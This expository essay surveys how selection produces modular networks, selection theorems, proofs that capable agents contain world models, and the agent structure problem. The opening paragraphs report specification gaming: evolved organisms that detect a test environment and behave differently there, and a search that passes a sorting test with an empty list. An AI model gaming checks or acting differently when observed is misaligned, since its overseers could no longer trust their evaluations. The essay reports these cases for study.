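Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving and scored them by their speed. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. In another experiment, a search had to repair a faulty sorting program. It found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

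A third case involved Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to remove mutants that reproduced faster than their parents, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing in it, while still reproducing quickly outside it.

A collection of memorable cases cannot show how often selection produces solutions that exploit the score. The cases also differ in how easily a person could catch the fault. Anyone who reads the repaired sorting program will see that it returns an empty list, but someone who had traced every wire in Thompson's circuit might still miss a comparable trick.

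### Measuring how modular a network is

Thompson was not surprised that his circuit had no clear modules, since nothing in the search favoured them. Researchers who want to know when selection does produce modules usually measure them with a score called Q. It treats a module as a group of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. For a given division into modules,

Q = Σ [*e*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²],

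where the sum runs over the modules. Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *e* is the number inside the module and *d* is the number of link ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share one would expect if the link ends were paired at random.

Suppose a network consists of two triangles joined by one link. It has seven links and therefore 14 link ends. Each triangle contains three links and seven link ends, so

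Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36.

If three links join the triangles instead, one between each pair of matching corners, the network has nine links and Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − (9/18)²) ≈ 0.17. Treating either network as a single module gives Q = 0. A network's score is the highest Q of any division into modules. Checking every division of a large network would take too long, so researchers use an approximate method.

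### Changing goals with shared subgoals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. With a constant goal, selection produced tangled designs. When the goal switched repeatedly between different combinations of the same subgoals, the designs became modular.

Their neural networks took input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. One goal was to detect whether there was an object on both sides, and the other was to detect whether there was an object on at least one side. The modular networks had one group of nodes for each side and a small final part that combined the two groups' outputs.

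When the goal changes from "both" to "either", a modular network only has to change its final part. A tangled network may have to change many connections, and a change that helps with one pattern can spoil the answer to another. The modular network therefore recovers sooner and leaves more copies. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) exactly solve a simplified model of this process to explain why modules appear quickly and why changing goals can speed up evolution. Their model covers only this mechanism, so it is much narrower than the general theorems about what selected agents must contain.

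Some evidence comes from living bacteria. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, found a correlation between how modular a bacterium's metabolic network is and how much its environment varies. This fits the theory, though bacteria in variable environments also differ from others in many other ways. Parter and colleagues also note that in simulations with a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its score and make it less modular. A modular starting design may therefore not stay modular during a long search.

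The effect does not appear in every simulation. One informal attempt to repeat the retina experiment with a simpler rule for choosing parents produced tangled networks whether or not the goals changed. Repeatedly switching between the same two goals might also favour a tangled network that happens to need only a small change for that switch. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model of hosts and parasites in which the target alternated but modularity did not increase under any setting tested.

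The kind of mutation may matter too. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modules arise when the goal itself has separate parts and mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number. They do not arise when mutations add a random number. For example, multiplying a weak connection of 0.01 by 1.5 raises it only to 0.015, while adding 0.5 raises it to 0.51. Multiplication therefore tends to keep unneeded connections close to zero.

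In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) propose a route to modularity other than changing goals. They suggest that modules can evolve when a network has to acquire new patterns of gene activity and preserve the old ones, because separate modules stop the patterns from interfering with each other.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. Each network had to decide whether there was an object on both sides of the same kind of retina, and to answer correctly for all 256 possible patterns. Half of the 16 patterns on each side were objects, so the right answer was "yes" for 64 patterns, and a network that always answered "no" would have scored 75%.

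They compared two forms of selection. The first was based only on the percentage of correct answers. The second also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Because correct answers mattered more, the cost affected selection only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 runs, with a population of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations. The table gives medians, except in the third row.

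| Measure | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment on 50 networks per condition, all of which already answered every pattern correctly. To get 50 such networks for the "both" goal, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it.

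Adding a connection cost also improved the main score. A map of the possible networks showed perfect ones at many levels of modularity and cost, so selection for correct answers alone did not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular. The cost moved the population towards networks with fewer connections to adjust, where good solutions were easier to find.

Several controls make this explanation more convincing. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Replacing the cost with a random number did not give similar results, so the benefit did not come from just having a second objective. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one also failed to produce modular networks. The cost still worked when the positions of the inputs were shuffled, which shows that the two halves of the retina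 did not have to be physically separate.

The same experiments partly replicate Kashtan and Alon's result. Changing goals produced about as much modularity as the connection cost when the goals changed at the best rate, but much less when they changed slowly. Combining the two produced the most modularity. A separate research group that had read an early version of the paper also found the effect of the connection cost when optimising the layout of computer chips, and Clune and colleagues found it in two further sets of logic problems. All these networks were tiny by the standards of current models, with at most 23 nodes in the retina experiment, including the eight inputs.

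The faster adaptation is harder to explain than the modules. The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections were more modular but also sparser, and a network with fewer connections has fewer to change. The new goals also reused the old subgoals, which is when modules should help most. The experiment does not show that such networks would adapt faster to an unrelated task.

### Modules within modules

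*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a later study by an overlapping group, tested whether a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. In the main task, a network received eight bits in four pairs. For the input 00 11 01 11, it could first check whether both bits in each pair are 1, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. It could then check whether the first two results differ and whether the last two differ, which gives 1 and 1. Finally, it could check that both are 1 and output "true". Selection depended only on the output, so networks did not have to follow these steps.

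Networks evolved with a connection cost were more modular and hierarchical than those evolved without one, and they found solutions in fewer generations. The networks without the cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer, although they eventually performed about as well.

Mengistu and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the intermediate answers. They counted a step as solved if some node's output was above a threshold exactly when the answer to that step was "true", or exactly when it was "false". Networks that evolved with a cost solved far more of the steps. The share of steps solved correlated with hierarchy (0.96) and modularity (0.87). This count is a better guide to readability than Q because it identifies a node that a person can label with a question.

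In another condition, Mengistu and colleagues kept the connection cost but selected against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved without a cost, but they were still more hierarchical and adapted faster. Hierarchy can therefore evolve without much modularity. Whether hierarchy itself speeds up adaptation is less certain, because the networks may also have been sparser, and the researchers acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of the benefit.

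### Modules that match no human concept

A high Q shows that a network divides into groups, but not what the groups do. In the retina task, one module might read pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and another the rest. With few links between them, the network could score well on Q even though neither module computed anything a person would think to look for. Q is also calculated from the links alone, not the signals they carry. Two modules joined by a single link may depend heavily on each other, while signals on several other links may cancel out.

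A network can divide its inputs sensibly and still not produce readable answers. In Clune and colleagues' retina runs with a connection cost, the left and right inputs fell into different modules 56% of the time, but only 39% of the networks had one node that perfectly answered the left question and another that perfectly answered the right one. So in at least about 17% of runs, the network separated the two sides but did not represent both answers in single nodes. A module might instead pass on two signals that give the answer only when combined.

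The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Modularity was lower than on the ordinary retina task but still higher than without the connection cost. Some of the modularity in an evolved network may therefore come from the connection cost rather than from the structure of the problem.

Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, tested whether evolved modules match the ones people expect. Some searches rewarded a high Q, and others rewarded agreement with a division the researchers had specified. For the retina task, this division was between left and right inputs. The second task was to make a simulated six-legged robot walk. Each leg can move in three ways, and the researchers recommended one module for each kind of movement. The table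 shows how many of the final networks, from 50 runs each, matched the recommended division.

| Second objective | Retina | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| High Q | 22% | 0% |
| Agreement with the recommended division | 92% | 42% |

On the robot task, networks selected for high Q performed about as well as those selected for the recommended division. Other ways of organising the controller evidently worked too, and an engineer looking for one module per kind of movement would not have found it. Rewarding a population for having many different divisions produced the best walkers.

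Specifying a division gives the designer more control over the structure, but it can reduce performance. When Ellefsen and colleagues scattered the retina's target patterns at random, so that the task no longer had left and right parts, both the recommended division and the reward for high Q performed worse than selecting for correct answers alone.

Most searches over harnesses have built people's concepts into the design in advance. MAPE fixed the stages of an agent's memory before its search began, just as the later Hayek machine gave its programs meaningful operations to combine. MAPE and MemCodex also counted money or tokens, but neither penalized connections between components. A penalty on tokens may remove a summary that uses many of them while leaving a setting that uses few but that six other parts depend on. A search could apply the lesson of the retina experiment more directly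 by penalizing every component that reads or changes another's data. That might keep a harness less tangled, but an engineer would still have to check whether each part does one job that a person can name.

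## Selection theorems: what can be proved about selected agents

A selection theorem would go beyond particular experiments on circuits and small networks by proving what selection must produce whenever certain conditions hold. In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme to find such theorems. Researchers would start from a selection pressure, such as natural selection, training or the need to make a profit, and work out what kind of agent survives it.

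Wentworth uses "type signature", a term from programming, for the data structures that represent an agent's goals and its knowledge of the world, the inputs and outputs that connect its parts, and the way these parts relate to the physical system. An engineer can read much of this from a harness, because somebody wrote its parts separately. Nobody did that for a trained network or an evolved circuit, so a theorem would be more useful there.

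Some selection theorems prove only that agents without a certain property do worse than others. They don't prove that the selection process removes those agents, which has to be shown separately.

### Agents that nobody can exploit

Wentworth's main example is a family of results called coherence theorems. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap it likes. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again, and ends up with what it started with but $3 poorer. The theorems show that an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it gave each outcome a probability and a value, and chose the action with the highest expected value.

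This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The environment must present choices as bets with outcomes specified in advance, and the agent must care only about those outcomes. DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer, adds that the agent's preferences must stay the same over time, must not depend on how it reached its current position, and must cover every pair of options. Rohin Shah, a commenter, points out that the argument also requires a resource, such as money, that the agent does not value for its own sake. Otherwise, an agent that pays for a series of swaps that returns it to where it started might enjoy swapping.

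Wentworth accepts that the existing selection theorems have serious problems. He thinks humans lack a utility function (a single scale of value), even though evolution selects against waste, because the theorems' assumptions are too strong to hold for humans. He wants theorems with weaker assumptions.

### An agent that acts like a committee

The coherence theorems assume that an agent has no internal state, meaning that nothing carried over from the past affects its choices. This assumption fails for many agents. Wentworth ran into the problem when he tried to apply the theorems to financial markets. Traders make only the exchanges that suit everyone involved, so the final result depends on who owned what at the start.

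He argues that an agent with internal state can avoid losses without maximising a single utility function. It can instead act like a committee of subagents with different utility functions, accepting a change only if it leaves none of them worse off. These subagents are tendencies within one agent, unlike the separately running sub-agents in Anthropic's research system.

Suppose an agent scores three plans for speed and safety.

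| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| A′ | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |

The agent switches plans only if at least one score rises and neither falls, so it will switch from A′ to A but never between B and either of the others. No single utility function explains these choices. Under such a function, refusing to switch in either direction would mean that A and A′ are each as valuable as B. They would then be as valuable as each other, and the agent would have no reason to switch from A′ to A. Yet nobody can exploit this agent, because no series of switches leads it back to its starting plan at a loss.

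The argument describes behaviour, and the program behind it may just compare two pairs of numbers. Selection could also put several real decision-makers inside one network, and researchers have suggested five ways this might happen:

- An animal that will learn a predator's strength only at the last moment may have to plan to fight and to flee in parallel.
- Training may find several small circuits and a switch between them more easily than one large circuit that serves every goal.
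- A network that has to predict other agents may build models of them, which then influence its own actions.
- If food is always scarce but predators come and go, separate systems for the two may evolve more easily, much as changing goals produced modules in Kashtan and Alon's networks.
- Parts that oppose each other can expose each other's mistakes, as in training methods that pair an actor with a critic.

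These are conjectures with suggested experiments, and none of them is a theorem.

### Must a capable agent know how its world works?

About two years after Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa commented that he had seen little further research on selection theorems. Several results have appeared since then, mostly about world models, which predict the effects of each action.

The good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, supposedly proves that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that, under strong assumptions, it proves only that the controller's actions follow a fixed rule. The rule could be to do the same thing in every situation, which requires no knowledge of the system.

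Their own theorem applies to a simple world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state exactly and does not choose its actions at random.

The agent receives goals made of steps, which it must complete now, next or eventually. A goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

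The performance condition is that, for every goal up to depth *n*,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

With *δ* = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 35% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know how the door works or how the robot is programmed can estimate this probability by offering the robot a series of bets.

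1. The investigator sets a goal with two alternatives. Either the robot turns left, then presses the button ten times and the door opens at most *k* times, or it turns right first and the door opens more than *k* times. The robot closes the door again after each success.
2. The investigator notes which way the robot turns.
3. The investigator raises *k* from 0 until the robot switches from right to left.
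4. The value of *k* at the switch, divided by the number of presses, is the estimate.

The table gives the chance of success for the two bets near the switch.

| *k* | Left: opens at most *k* times | Right: opens more than *k* times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 24.9% |

A perfect robot switches at *k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. With *δ* = 0.1, a robot may still turn right at *k* = 3, because 48.6% is more than nine-tenths of 51.4%. It must turn left at *k* = 4, so the estimate is either 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the world. The investigator needs to observe only the robot's first moves, not the door.

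If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, because each press takes two steps and the opening turn adds one. For the robot with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.16 with ten presses and at most 0.05 with 100. Nearly the same bound holds for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (*δ* = 0.9), but only if it meets the condition for goals with 1,000 presses. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

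The guarantee is weak for rare events. If pressing the button breaks the door one time in 1,000, the bound for 100 presses and *δ* = 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the performance condition without knowing the accident is possible.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only the next state. Such an agent just has to know which action is best. If all actions had the same effects, for example, any choice would be optimal, and an observer could not infer the probabilities of those effects from the agent's choices.

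They tested a simplified version of the procedure in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. For goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 when the agents had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 after 10,000. The procedure worked fairly well even though the agents failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. But these agents had been built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire it.

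### Agents that guess, fail or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as *δ* is below ½. This method of proof requires that limit because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its bet always succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, yet its choices contain no information about the door.

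Cifuentes also proves the theorem for agents that cannot fully observe the world, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. After choosing a bet, the agent can move at random and will eventually press the button often enough, perhaps without knowing it. It needs to know only one thing about the world, the probability that decides the bet. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less.

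A more realistic condition is that the agent does well on average, since a coding agent may be good at most tasks and hopeless at a few. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for this case. If *δ̄* is the average shortfall over all the bets, and *n* is now the number of attempts in a bet, the average error is at most

*t*/√*n* + *δ̄*/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*,

where *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) and *t* = √[(1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)]. The number *γ*, between 0 and ½, sets how far the better bet's chance must be above 50% for the bet to count as clear-cut. With *γ* = ¼, *c* is ⅔, so an average shortfall of 2% adds 3 percentage points to the bound. More attempts do not reduce this part, because the agent may be consistently wrong about a small part of the world. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, greater depth can make up for any failure rate below 100%.

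### Recoverable information and separate parts

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the model is a separate part that an engineer could inspect or replace.

Two invented robots illustrate the difference. The first stores the number 0.35 and calculates the odds of each bet. The second stores only a list of answers for bets on 100 presses: turn right for *k* from 0 to 34, and left for *k* from 35 to 100. Both switch at 35, so the investigator gets an estimate of 0.35 from either. If somebody installs a better button that works 60% of the time, an engineer only has to change one number in the first robot, and all its plans involving the door will use the new value. To update the second, the engineer has to change 25 answers on this list and the affected answers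 on any other list that depends on the door.

The theorem also doesn't show where a coding agent stores the information. The agent's choices come from the model and the harness together, so the knowledge behind them might be in the model's parameters, in saved notes or in a tool. Because the theorem depends only on performance, it applies both to an agent that engineers assembled and to one that a search selected, and it gives no reason to expect either to have a more readable world model than the other.

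Nayebi also shows that, under certain assumptions about minimality, any two agents with almost no shortfall must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, but only "up to invertible recoding". One agent might therefore store "door open" in a single labelled variable, while another spreads it over a thousand numbers. The paper also derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate blocks. But like a high Q score in an evolved network, dividing information into groups need not give an engineer a removable part.

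Researchers have to look inside a network to find where it keeps its information. They often train a probe, a small program that predicts something about the world, such as the position on a game board, from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change accordingly. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe trained on the right answers may itself supply part of the world model it seems to find. Their procedure avoids this problem but doesn't show where the network keeps its information.

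Designing the parts in advance does not guarantee a readable model. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner argued that if engineers label some parameters "world model" and others "preferences" but train the system only to reduce errors, the contents may not match the labels. Steiner would rather choose directly what we want to read from a system. Wentworth replied that such a reading can mislead if it does not fit the system. For example, a single best guess with a margin of error is a poor summary of a model that expects one of two very different outcomes.

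The method is also hard to apply to large environments. The random worlds had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and each needs its own series of bets. A software project has far too many states to list, since even 1,000 bits of text can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence about what capable agents must know in principle than as a way to examine a coding agent.

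### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant asked this question in 2019, according to *Agent structure problem*, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. The answer matters for safety because, as *Behavior versus structure* notes, a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas one with an agent-like structure would do so generally.

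Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) uses a working definition of agent-like structure with three parts: a world model that the agent updates as it observes, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of the agent's values. These resemble the components that engineers add to agents, so if strong selection for performance always produced them, selected agents would have a structure similar to that of engineered ones.

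The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. It can behave exactly like an agent without containing a model, planner or values. But it has to be enormous. With ten possible observations per step, it needs 10²⁰ entries for step 20 alone.

Altair therefore suggests running every candidate program in a varied set of environments, discarding the programs that perform badly and then those that are too long. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that even the most efficiently encoded lookup table keeps growing as entries are added, and eventually needs a longer program than one that computes the answers. Adding environments for which the tables have no entries is another way to exclude them.

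The hoped-for theorem would set a minimum on how much agent-like structure a program must have, given its length, running time and performance. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the key terms, including "structure". If the limit on program length is too strict, no program can perform well, so Altair proposes setting it at the length of a genuine agent.

Even without lookup tables, a simple rule may be enough. In mazes without loops, a short program that always follows the left wall reaches the exit every time, so selection on such mazes gives no advantage to a planner. Many of the improvements in Yang and colleagues' evolved coding harnesses were also simple rules, such as compiling before submitting, although a capable model carried them out.

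Some people defend the conjecture by arguing that only an agent could have worked out the right entries for such a table, so the agent-like structure would exist in the table's history. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who has only the finished table and wants to predict its behavior in a new situation.

A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* objected that tables, sets of rules and world models are all equivalent if they are complex enough. The post's author replied that only a couple of structures would remain after tests in enough environments, and suggested measuring how much of a given structure a program has. But a long enough table can pass any finite set of tests, so the reply also needs a limit on length.

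Current searches over harnesses rarely impose one, which is partly why evolved agents can grow so large. A penalty on the resources an agent uses when it runs, like the one in MAPE, is not a substitute, because looking something up in a huge table can take very little compute. So even if someone proved Altair's theorem, it might not apply to the agents these searches produce.

DragonGod doubts that the theorems should be about agents. A language model that has only learned to continue text is powerful but doesn't fit the usual idea of an agent well, so DragonGod would prefer theorems about optimisation processes and whatever they produce. Coding agents are an awkward case for either approach, because a search may select the harness while a separate training process produces the model, and the structure that makes the system act like an agent may depend on both.
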